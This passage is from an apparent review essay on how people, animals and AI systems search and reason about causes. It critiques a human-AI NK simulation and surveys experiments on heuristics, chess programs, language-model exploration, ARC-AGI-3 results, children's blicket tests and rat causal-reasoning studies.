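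Csaszar and Levinthal (2016), in *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, point out that none of the mental models in that simulation was systematically better than the others. In their own version, managers look for better mental models as well as better choices. A car maker who thinks about safety and mileage will build different cars from one who thinks about speed and style. If there are 20 dimensions and managers consider two at a time, they have 190 possible pairs. In the short run, the simulated managers did best by improving their choices under their existing model. Over longer periods, they did better by splitting their effort between the two searches. Although these managers reason about the effects of their actions, a more accurate model led to worse results under some conditions.

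### Sen and Jakkaraju's two searchers

Unlike the searchers so far, which all check their payoffs, each of Sen and Jakkaraju's agents writes a string of 0s and 1s. The first entries are random, and the agent sets each later entry by averaging the ones before it. Sen and Jakkaraju take the names N and K from the NK model, using N for the length of the string and K for how many earlier entries the agent looks back at. The AI's string is always longer than the human's because they assume that a computer can consider more choices.

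The two agents average differently. The human gives recent entries more weight, which stands for a mental shortcut, while the AI weights them all equally, which Sen and Jakkaraju call rule-based search. An average of at least 0.5 gives a 1, and anything lower gives a 0. In their example, both agents look back at the five entries 0, 0, 0, 1, 1:

H: (1×0 + 2×0 + 3×0 + 4×1 + 5×1) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 9/15 = 0.6, so the next entry is 1.

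AI: (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2/5 = 0.4, so the next entry is 0.

A third agent, which they call a "hallucinatory" AI, ignores the past and tosses a coin.

An agent's payoff is the share of 1s in its string, and the joint payoff is the average of the human's and the AI's payoffs. In separate tasks, neither agent sees the other's string. In sequenced tasks, the second agent starts from C of the first agent's entries. When the human goes first, the AI works through the human's entries until they run out, then continues either from its own entries or by tossing coins. The results are averages over 1,000 runs for each combination of settings.

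Sen and Jakkaraju report four main results:

- In separate tasks, the joint payoff was highest when the AI's string was about five times as long as the human's and the human looked back at less than half as many entries as the AI.
- When the AI went first, the pair did best if the human borrowed only a few of its entries, and heavy borrowing lowered the payoff.
- An expert human followed by an AI did best of all, with an average joint payoff of 0.66. The highest payoff with the AI first was 0.43.
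- After a weak human, the coin-tossing AI did slightly better than the rule-following one.

They say the third result occurs because an expert starts in a promising region, which the AI then improves on, whereas a human who goes second ignores most of what the AI found. They say the fourth occurs because randomness frees a weak human from a local peak. They also suggest that a researcher could use the model to plan how a firm's people and AI should work together, knowing only how the firm's work is divided up and not its name or industry.

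### Checking the results

The explanation about local peaks can't be right, because the payoff has none. If the payoff is the share of 1s, changing a 0 to a 1 raises the payoff whatever the other entries are. This is the NK model with K = 0, which has a single peak where every entry is 1. In Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation, K changes how far back an agent looks but doesn't make the landscape more rugged.

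Randomness can help a searcher on a landscape that really is rugged. A searcher stuck at 111 in the three-choice example has a one in three chance of landing on 100 if it changes two choices at random. But the coin-tossing AI in this simulation doesn't change any of the human's entries, so the human doesn't escape from a local peak. Suppose only 20% of a weak human's entries are 1s and the AI's string is very long. The rule-following AI starts from mostly 0s and writes almost only 0s, so the joint payoff is about (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. About half of the coin-tossing AI's entries are 1s, so the joint payoff is about (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. Sen and Jakkaraju report a smaller gap, but its direction follows from this arithmetic.

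The two agents hardly search at all, because the random starting entries and the difference in weights determine every later entry. The AI writes a 1 only if at least half of the last K entries are 1s. Adding that 1 and dropping the oldest entry can't reduce the number of 1s in the next K entries it uses, so it keeps writing 1s forever. In the same way, once it has written a 0 from its own entries, it writes only 0s. The human, who puts more weight on recent entries, also ends up repeating the same digit. If we continue the example to 20 entries, the human writes fifteen 1s in a row and scores 17/20 = 0.85, while the AI writes fifteen 0s and scores 2/20 = 0.1.

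Lock-in also undermines the finding about how much a human should borrow from an AI that goes first. The human copies entries from the beginning of the AI's string, where the first K entries are random. The best results came when C was less than half of the AI's K, so the human borrowed only random entries and nothing the AI had worked out.

The reported payoffs don't fit the stated rule either. If the starting entries are fair coin tosses, every starting string is as likely as the same string with its 0s and 1s swapped. The rule treats the two strings alike, except that ties go to 1. The average payoff in separate tasks should therefore be at least 0.5, apart from small chance variations. Sen and Jakkaraju report 49 averages for separate tasks, ranging from 0.217 to 0.476. All of them are below the 0.5 that two agents tossing coins would score, as are all but one of the averages with the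 AI first.

The mismatch may come partly from how the program handled ties. In a worked example, the human has written 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the AI looks at four entries at a time. For its second entry, the AI averages 0, 1, 1, 0 and gets 0.5. The stated rule gives a 1, but Sen and Jakkaraju print a 0, and they do the same at the fifth entry. Their AI ends up with 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a payoff of 0.75, whereas the stated rule would make all eight entries 1. If the program also counted ties as 0, payoffs in separate tasks would fall below 0.5, but only to about 0.31 at the lowest, so something else in the program must also differ from the description.

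The formula for the human is another candidate. Sen and Jakkaraju write that recent entries count for more, and their example follows this, but the printed formula gives the oldest entry the most weight. Applied to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, those weights give (5×0 + 4×0 + 3×0 + 2×1 + 1×1)/15 = 3/15 = 0.2, so the human would choose 0, like the AI, and the example would no longer show a difference between them. Read literally, the subscripts in both agents' formulas also leave out the latest entry. These could be typing errors that never affected the program, but checking that would require the code.

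Even the advantage of a long AI string depends on the other settings. In the table of separate tasks, a fairly broad AI search does best at moderate values of what Sen and Jakkaraju call task complexity, but the narrowest search does best at the second-highest value.

### Who counts as an expert

The comparison between 0.66 and 0.43 is the most useful result for managers, if it holds up. But "expert" means something different in each kind of task. In separate tasks, an expert is a human who looks back at many entries. When the AI goes first, the expert is one who borrows a fairly large number of the AI's entries. When the human goes first, the expert is one whose own string earned a high payoff.

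The last definition selects people by their results. Since the human's payoff makes up half of the joint payoff, selecting successful humans raises the joint payoff whatever the AI does. A human who scored 0.82 would produce a joint payoff of 0.66 even with an AI that chose by coin toss. Sen and Jakkaraju didn't apply the same selection to the humans who followed an AI, so the comparison can't show that one order is better than the other.

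They also offer an everyday illustration. Someone who asks a language model for a regression of price on demand, with a specified time lag and controls for differences between individuals, gets a better answer than someone who asks it to analyse the data and then picks from what it suggests. This is plausible, but the person making the specific request knows which influences could mislead the analysis, and the simulated human does not. The illustration therefore supports letting a person who understands the problem move first, but for a reason that the simulation leaves out.

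### Separate, sequential and interactive search

Sen and Jakkaraju say their work extends a theory by Raisch and Fomina (2025), in *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence*, about organisations that use AI on problems they haven't explored. Raisch and Fomina compare three processes with people solving the problem alone. Autonomous search by the AI produces more distant solutions. Sequential search, in which people and AI take turns, produces more local ones. Interactive search produces more solutions that recombine existing ideas.

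In the NK model, a distant solution differs from the current one in many choices at once. A furniture maker might find one by letting an AI design a chair from scratch, without the firm's usual materials or shapes. If its designers instead gave the AI a finished sketch to improve, the result would probably stay close to the sketch. Sen and Jakkaraju's sequenced tasks are partly similar, because the second agent inherits the first one's entries. But they measure the quality of a result, not its distance from the starting point, so their numbers neither support nor contradict the theory.

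Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation does not model interactive search, because the first agent never sees what the second one did with its work. People who work with a language model often go back and forth with it. A designer can reject a suggested chair, explain that it would tip over, and ask for another. *Hybrid Problem-Solving with Large Language Models* (Raisch, 2025) discusses work with systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini in reply to two published letters about the theory, "Iterative Alternative Evaluation" and "An Assemblage Perspective". Evaluating alternatives, the topic in the first letter's title, is the step most obviously missing from the simulation, since neither agent ever does it.

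### Agency in the simulation

Sen and Jakkaraju's simulated human and AI would still write the same strings if 0s became good and 1s bad, so neither would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

The simulation therefore can't show that AI is an agent without causal reasoning, because by that test the simulation contains no agents. It doesn't count against the claim either, since real AI systems can learn from the results of what they do. Sen and Jakkaraju call both searchers agents before the first run, but the label has no effect on the results.

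The simulation also doesn't compare human reasoning with machine extrapolation. The simulated human and AI both extrapolate, each using weights that don't change with the problem, so the labels on their formulas could be swapped without changing the mathematics. An earlier version of the paper nevertheless linked the human's shortcut to people's sensitivity to context, and the AI's equal weights to extrapolating the past regardless of context.

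The latest version keeps the same weights and example but calls the human's method "satisficing" and the AI's "optimizing". Satisficing means stopping once an option is good enough, but the simulated human has no standard for what is good enough and stops only when its string is full. Optimizing means looking for the best option, but the AI never compares two options. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real people satisfice or give more weight to recent experience.

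Despite these problems, one modest lesson holds. A system that continues whatever pattern it receives will extend both good and bad work, so the quality of its starting point matters a great deal. The same would be true of a spreadsheet formula, so the lesson doesn't depend on agency.

We could learn more from a simulation in which the searchers observed their payoffs and the payoffs changed partway through. One searcher could extrapolate from its past choices, another could learn by trial and error, and a third could plan with a causal model. We could then see which adapted, and how quickly. Sen and Jakkaraju name reinforcement learning among the behaviours their model leaves out, and adding it would give their AI a reason to prefer a 1 to a 0.

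## Experiments on how people search, compared with how machines search

In Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation, the human searches narrowly and settles for what is good enough, while the AI searches broadly and applies one rule throughout. They assumed this contrast without testing it. Psychologists have studied how real people search since at least the 1940s, and researchers have recently begun giving people and language models the same tasks. The contrast fits chess programs fairly well but language models badly, and it leaves out how much people change their search as results come in.

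### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued that people rarely look for the best option, because comparing every option takes more time, knowledge and calculation than anyone has. Instead they satisfice, taking the first option that meets some standard. On the three-choice landscape in the previous section, a satisficer who wants a payoff of at least 0.65 stops on reaching 111 (payoff 0.70) and never finds 100 (payoff 0.83). An optimiser would have to rule out all the other combinations, which soon becomes impractical as the number of choices grows.

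Simon thought we could judge a shortcut only in relation to the environment it is used in. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) say in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* that later researchers neglected this point. For example, stopping at 0.70 is sensible when each trial means opening a factory, but lazy when it takes a second.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein turned Simon's idea into an algorithm called take-the-best, which chooses between two options on the strength of a single clue. Suppose someone has to say whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants:

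1. If they have heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one.
2. If they have heard of both, they recall the most reliable clue to a city's size.
3. If the clue is true of one city and not the other, they choose the city it is true of and stop.
4. Otherwise they try the next most reliable clue, and they guess if they run out of clues.

A clue's reliability, or validity, is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can separate. Gigerenzer (2008) writes this as R/(R + W), where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. For German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, having a football team in the top division has a validity of 0.87.

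| Clue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Exposition site | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Top-division football team | 0.87 | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | No | Yes |

The algorithm stops at the fifth clue and picks Hamburg, which is correct. It never reaches the licence plate clue, which favours Cologne. Someone who counted all nine clues in the data would find a tie and have to guess. Given Essen and Dortmund, the algorithm stops at the football clue and wrongly picks Dortmund, although Essen had about 28,000 more people.

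Gigerenzer and Goldstein quizzed simulated people on every pair of 83 cities, varying how much each person knew about the cities. Take-the-best averaged 65.8% correct, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, averaged 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of about six of a possible 20 facts per question.

In this test, both the regression weights and the order of the clues came from the same cities that appeared in the quiz. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a harder test on 20 data sets, about subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tried it on the other half. Regression fell from 77% correct on the half used for fitting to 68% on the new half, while take-the-best fell only from 75% to 71%. Regression had partly fitted its weights to chance patterns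 in the first half, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics* that simple heuristics avoid much of this because they rely on the strongest clues and ignore the noise in the rest.

People may therefore have two reasons to use shortcuts. The brain has limited computing power, which *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* uses to defend human thinking against the charge that it is full of flaws. Data are also limited, so using all of them can make predictions worse. More computing power removes only the first reason. Sen and Jakkaraju assume that AI can do without shortcuts because it has so much computing power, but an AI with few examples to learn from can still do better by ignoring some information.

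### Shortcuts as a source of error

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman took a much less favourable view of human heuristics. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and its median estimate was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median estimate was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

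Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result. The running product starts higher when the large numbers come first, so the group that saw them in that order guessed higher, and both groups adjusted too little. This kind of finding helps explain why Kahneman would rather trust an algorithm, since a calculator gives the same answer in either order.

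Gigerenzer objects that much of this research treats people as irrational whenever they break a rule of logic or probability, even if their method works well in ordinary life. That objection is fair for some of the experiments but not for this one, because nobody disputes the correct product. The students' method was still reasonable for a five-second estimate. Extrapolating from a few steps works when the later steps resemble the early ones, but it gives a badly wrong answer when the total grows as fast as this one does.

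### How a game-playing program searches

A game-playing program starts from the current position and builds a tree of the moves it could make, the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on. The tree grows too fast to complete. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so two moves by each side give around 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences. The program therefore stops partway and quickly estimates how good each position is, for example by adding up points for the pieces each side has left.

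*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example of a program searching for a move. Black can make one of two moves, A or B, and the program estimates their values at 2.3 and 1.8. It examines A first because A has the higher value, and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with positions worth 4.8, 5.2 and 0.3. White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the program lowers its value for A from 2.3 to 0.3. B now has the higher value, so the program examines it next.

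Pruning means leaving parts of the tree unexplored, which is sometimes safe. If the program had already calculated that B was worth at least 1.8 whatever White did, then finding the reply that reduces A to 0.3 would be enough to reject A, and the program could skip A's other replies. Dropping every move with a low estimate is riskier. It saves a lot of time, but the program may miss a sacrifice that wins three moves later.

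Computer scientists call the estimate a heuristic. It is also a shortcut in the psychologist's sense, since counting pieces ignores most of what is on the board. But a computer scientist's heuristic can guide a search that is still guaranteed to find the best answer. Many route planners, for example, estimate the remaining distance to a town by drawing a straight line, and no road can be shorter than that. If the distance driven so far plus the straight line is already longer than a complete route the planner has found, it can discard the unfinished route without missing the shortest one. A satisficer or someone using take-the-best has no such guarantee.

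### Learning the estimate

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on an estimate of how good a position was. Its engineers had largely designed this estimate by hand, using about 8,000 features of the position. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared 20 years later, learned to make its own estimates. Its designers gave it the rules of chess and a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. The network's outputs were useless at first, but the program then played millions of games against itself. Training on these games moved the network's predictions closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the moves that ranked highest in the search.

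A better estimate reduces the need to search. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, and they rarely mentioned more than about 100 positions before choosing a move. To get the machine figures below, we multiply the speed each program's developers reported by an assumed three minutes per move.

| Player | Positions per second | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|
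| Chess master | Less than 1 | Usually dozens, rarely over 100 |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | About 11 million |
| Deep Blue | 126 million | About 23 billion |

The masters may have considered positions without mentioning them, but no plausible correction for this would close a gap this large. AlphaZero was a much stronger player than Deep Blue and examined about 2,000 times fewer positions. Learning from experience made machine search more like a chess master's in this one respect.

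### Search by a language model

Language models can search without building a tree. *Schema* (2026) describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games where players must work out what their actions do and what counts as winning. A language model writes a program meant to reproduce the game, checks it against what happens on the screen, and revises it when they don't match. It can then try out plans in the program before using up moves in the real game. This planning reduced the number of moves it needed.

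"Rule-based" is a good description of Deep Blue, which applied the same written procedure to every position. It is partly accurate for AlphaZero, which had a fixed search procedure but learned to evaluate positions through training. It fits the language model poorly, because nobody wrote a rule that determines which program the model tries next. Its choice depends on everything it has written so far, including its explanation of why the last attempt failed, and it can change its method halfway through.

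A brain runs on fixed physical laws, just as a language model runs on fixed arithmetic, so at that level the label "fixed" doesn't distinguish people from machines.

### People on rugged landscapes

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, tested how people search the kind of NK landscape described in the previous section. In one version of the experiment, participants sell pictures to an alien whose taste they don't know. Each picture combines ten symbols that the participant can switch on or off, which gives 1,024 possible pictures. The strange setting keeps people from relying on what they already know about art or customers.

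Participants who had just done well stayed close to the successful picture, while those who kept failing gradually tried more distant ones. The ruggedness of the landscape affected their behaviour only by changing how often they succeeded or failed.

People also explored too much, because they gave up on small improvements too early. If only one of the ten possible single changes would improve a picture, a participant who tries only four of them before redesigning the whole picture has a 60% chance of missing it. In most earlier computer models of search, simulated people changed one thing at a time, with an occasional long jump. The real participants searched more widely than that, and unlike Sen and Jakkaraju's simulated human, they took their payoffs into account.

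### People thinking ahead

Van Opheusden's team tested whether people search a tree of possible moves, as game programs do. In the game they used, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The team wrote a program that searches a tree, prunes unpromising moves and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as a person might. After they fitted it to a person's earlier games, it predicted about 41% of that person's moves exactly. It also partly predicted how long people thought and which squares they looked at.

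In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their ratings rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, enough for a player to score about 63% against their former self. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning, which grew by roughly one move, and 46 to overlooking less. The players' estimates of positions got very slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points, and some of the gain remains unexplained. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who began with poorer estimates, all three abilities improved.

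Researchers can't observe planning depth directly, so these figures are reliable only if the program models the players well. The program estimated that they planned four to six moves ahead, more than the players reported. The team attributes the difference to the program often searching after its choice is settled, whereas people are better at knowing when to stop.

Planning further ahead doesn't always help either. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but overlooked more, and played no better.

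Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. It may come from both. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game, and someone who recognises a pattern faster has time to examine more positions.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that tree search is now the main framework cognitive scientists use to model how people plan, so it seems odd to treat it as distinctive of machines. The big difference between people and machines is how many branches each can search.

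### How widely each searches

Language models search less broadly than the chess program. Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, gave the alien game to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and compared 69 runs on each landscape with those of 69 people. On average, people changed 2.36 symbols from their best picture so far, while the model changed 1.31. People began with about four changes and the model with about two. The model's runs also resembled one another more than the people's did. These results are the opposite of what Sen and Jakkaraju assume.

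The same tendency appeared in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), which placed groups of AI agents on rugged landscapes. With default settings, language models reached payoffs of 84 to 91 and often missed the best region. Agents using Bayesian optimisation reached 97 to 100. This statistical method weighs how good an untried spot is likely to be against how little is known about it. Unlike the language models, these agents are the kind of broad, rule-based searchers Sen and Jakkaraju have in mind.

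Searching broadly isn't always better. In a small test of people and models navigating phone apps, *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that unsure participants tended to look at many options before following any of them. People who completed their tasks took 10.4 steps on average, compared with about 7.5 for GPT and Gemini. The models went more directly to the right screen, probably because app menus are conventional and a good guess is usually correct.

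Choosing what to explore can matter more than exploring widely. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared people and language models on the video game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. Only about 1.3% of the possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average and GPT-4o found 35, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. GPT-4o mostly tried the elements it had used least. People also favoured elements likely to lead to many new ones, such as "human", which leads to 83, over elements like "alien", which leads to one. o1 showed this preference even more strongly than people did.

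Some of o1's lead may come from memory, because lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online. But the result still makes it hard to say that language models in general explore worse than people. Pan and colleagues suggest that the weaker models decide before they have processed an element's potential, because in one of them signals related to the choice appeared in earlier layers than the signal for that potential. This inference is weak, since the model produces its answer only after the last layer.

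### When each stops

In the alien game, each participant had 24 turns and could at any point go back to selling their best picture. GPT-4o and the human participants stopped searching at similar rates, and about 20% of each group were still trying new pictures on the last turn. On the most rugged landscape, GPT-4o stopped somewhat earlier than people did. If people satisficed and machines optimised, we'd expect people to stop first.

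A smaller model ended its search more abruptly, settling for results that were good enough. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B had 48 chances to find the highest point of a hidden curve. It explored for about six of them and spent the rest close to peaks it had already found. In a related task, it sometimes stopped searching after one large reward and repeated the same choice.

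People seem better than machines at deciding when more thought is worthwhile. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players' thinking time reflects how much they stand to gain from thinking. A chess program can also divide up its time this way, but its designers have to give it a method.

### What each remembers

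A chess program can store millions of positions exactly, while a person keeps only a few in mind and forgets details between games. A language model's memory depends on the software around it, called a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the puzzle games partly because the official harness didn't retain its earlier reasoning. When the company let the model keep that reasoning, and condense it when it grew too long, the score tripled. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

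This makes it risky to infer how a model thinks from a low score. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle with an unfamiliar game.

### Seeing the problem differently

People's most convincing advantage was in abandoning a wrong idea of the problem. In the board game Concept, one player points to pictures as hints and the others guess a word. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) found that when both people and a language model got the answer, the model usually needed fewer guesses. When the answer was hard to find, models tended to persist in a wrong direction, while people reinterpreted the earlier hints. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model applies expectations from other video games, and if they mislead it, each further action reinforces the mistake.

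People also seem to notice sooner that conditions have changed. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compared people and models on bandit tasks, like the choice between the needle and the shutters. People mixed random choices with deliberate tests of options they knew little about. Models that reasoned before answering came closer to this pattern than models that didn't, but even the reasoning models made almost no deliberate tests when the rewards drifted over time.

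People's advantage has shrunk quickly. When Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every game and leading AI systems scored below 1%. By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the model, according to EconoTimes (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with an adapted harness.

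These scores measure efficiency as well as success, by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. As The Decoder points out, reasoning between moves doesn't count, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a model thought as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models grasp how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. The benchmark's organisers had expected successful AI systems to need far more exploration than people.

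Reframing may not explain the early failures either. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as text, keeping their logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.37% on the visual benchmark, but it cleared every level of the text versions, taking 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. Much of its difficulty with the originals was probably in seeing what was on the screen.

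People and language models still differ somewhat in how they search. Liu and Warrier (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the visual games, and compared them with language models. Both groups commonly tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a definite one. Half of the successful human attempts involved a qualitative picture of how the game worked, compared with 14% of the models' successful attempts. Such a picture isn't required for success, since the models often won without one.

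### Human shortcuts also extrapolate

Take-the-best is rule-based, because it applies the same steps to every pair of cities. It is also pattern extrapolation, because it relies on clues that went with large populations in the past continuing to do so. A football team doesn't make a city large. If a rich owner brought a top-division team to a small town, take-the-best would still count the team as a sign of a large population, much as the program with the barometer predicted good weather after pushing up the needle. A person who knew why the team was there could discount the clue, but only by going beyond the heuristic.

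The students who guessed the product were extrapolating too, and so are people in the alien game when they stay close to a picture that sold well. Many human heuristics are ways of extrapolating, so we can't contrast them with machine extrapolation.

People do more than this when they play four-in-a-row, because they work out what would follow from moves they haven't made. A chess program does the same. But both start with the rules, which specify exactly what each move does, so neither has to discover what causes what.

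## Experiments on causal reasoning and habit in people and animals

Outside board games, people and animals mostly have to learn for themselves what their actions cause. They are the clearest examples of agents we have, so if they often act without reasoning about causes, agents don't need to do so every time they act.

### Children and the blicket detector

Around 2000 the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues built a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. They told children that blickets make the machine go and asked which blocks were blickets. In 2001 they compared two demonstrations.

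| Demonstration | Block A alone | Block B alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | Once: music | Once: silence | Twice: music both times |
| Two causes | Three times: music each time | Three times: silence, then music twice | Never |

In both demonstrations, the box plays on two of the three occasions when B is on it. A learner that kept only a running average for each block, like the bandit program with the shutters, would rate B the same in both. Three- and four-year-olds usually called B a blicket in the second demonstration but were much less likely to in the first, where A could account for all the music. When the box was playing with both blocks on it and the experimenters asked the children to make it stop, those who had seen the first demonstration mostly took off only A.

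David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik made the test harder in 2004. Two blocks, A and B, set off the box together, and then the experimenter tried A by itself. If A alone did nothing, nearly all the children said that B was a blicket. If A alone set off the box, only 13% of the four-year-olds and half of the three-year-olds said that B was a blicket. B had done the same thing in both cases, so the children were using evidence about A to change their minds about B.

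Gopnik and Schulz, in *Mechanisms of theory formation in young children*, describe research suggesting that children have extensive causal knowledge by the age of five, in the form of intuitive theories. Younger children can sometimes predict an event without seeing that they could bring it about. Two-year-olds who watched a block slide into a stand by itself, after which a toy lit up, learned to look towards the toy when the block moved. But they rarely pushed the block to light up the toy themselves unless they had first seen a person push it.

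### Adults who can intervene

Adults find it hard to work out causes by watching. In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) told people about three aliens, some of whom could read the minds of others. Participants repeatedly saw what each alien was thinking, then had to choose which of 18 diagrams showed who was reading whom. They were right 18% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. After they could choose one alien, plant a thought in its head and see which of the others picked it up, they were right about a third of the time.

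So intervening helped, but most answers were still wrong, even though the system had only three parts. Watching can be enough to work out what causes what when causes always produce their effects. For example, an engineer who notices that power station B sometimes goes down alone, but A never does, can infer that A supplies B. The aliens' mind-reading was unreliable, which made the pattern much harder to see.

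People also seem to reason about causes mainly when a question requires it. Gerstenberg tells Stanford HAI that we judge whether one billiard ball knocked another into a hole by imagining what would have happened without the collision. In a 2017 experiment, he and his colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched one ball hit another near a gate. People who had to say whether the collision caused the result looked along the path the second ball would otherwise have taken, while those who only had to say how the shot turned out seldom did.

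### Rats that make their own tone

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal reasoning in rats*, gave rats a problem with the same structure as the barometer example. A light came before a tone on some trials and before food on others, so the causal graph was tone ← light → food. A rat that hears the tone has some reason to expect food, but it has none if it made the tone itself by pressing a lever, just as pushing down a barometer's needle is no reason to expect a storm.

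The *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006) reports that the experiment started with 32 rats, of which 23 gave usable data. In training, the light (or, for some rats, a clicking sound) came before the tone 24 times and before sugar water 24 times. A separate noise came together with sugar water 24 times. The rats had no lever until the test, when each press played the tone for some of them. Each of these presses also played the tone to a rat in the next box, whose own lever did nothing.

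Rats that produced the tone poked their noses into the food niche less often than rats that only heard it. Producing the noise did not reduce the poking in this way, which is what we'd expect if the rats took the noise to be a cause of the food. The rats had learned how the sounds related to food by passive observation, so they seemed to have worked out the effect of an intervention they had never tried.

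The statistical evidence was modest. The contrast between tone and noise only just reached the usual threshold for significance. In a second experiment with 40 rats, Blaisdell and colleagues trained half of them on a chain instead (tone → light → food), so those rats should still have expected food after making the tone. Making the tone reduced food-checking only in the rats trained on the common cause, but this contrast appeared between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended. During the tone, when the common-cause rats had most reason to expect food, the effect of making the tone didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

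A much simpler explanation is also possible: pressing a lever makes it physically hard for a rat to put its nose in a food niche. Blaisdell's team considered this and pointed out that rats producing the noise did both. But they hadn't recorded whether the presses happened during the sounds. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated the experiments and recorded this. Across the conditions, rats checked for food less when they pressed more. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, add that the replication didn't reproduce the key contrast, in which making a sound matters only after training on a common cause.

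Dwyer and Burgess appeal to a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894: we should never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. We can use the rule to choose which explanation to prefer, but not to show that rats don't reason. As Dwyer and Burgess concede, a person busy turning on a sprinkler at the front of the house can't also bring in the washing at the back. She may still know that the windows are wet because of the sprinkler and not rain.

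Blaisdell's group published further experiments in 2008, before these criticisms appeared. A lever press before the tone again reduced food-checking, but a different signal before the tone did not. They argued that rats treat their own actions as special because an action, unlike a passing signal, is independent of whatever normally causes the tone.

Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, found problems with both the causal reasoning and the lever competition explanations. They replicated the main effect in 20 rats and recorded several behaviours continuously. Rats that produced the tone checked for food less during it, but they had checked more than the others in the ten seconds before. Rats whose lever did nothing also checked for food shortly before pressing, stopped for a few seconds, and then resumed. These rats had produced no tone, so their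 pause can't have come from discounting one. Competition from the lever doesn't explain the results well either, because it would have had to delay a rat's return to the food by about 14 seconds.

Bowers and Timberlake think that a hungry rat grabs a lever as it would grab a cricket, at the climax of a feeding sequence already under way. They allow that such sequences might still produce the actions one would choose using a causal graph. In that case, the rat would at most have an implicit causal model, because evolution would have built the right response into its appetites without any reasoning by the rat. The feeding-sequence account explains the timing better than rival explanations, but it is based on a small experiment and doesn't account for everything Blaisdell's group reported in 2008.

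In *Can Rats Reason?*, Savanah says the stakes are high because some philosophers take rationality as a sign of self-consciousness. Agency doesn't seem to be at stake in the same way, because the rat is looking for food whichever explanation is right.

### When rats act from habit

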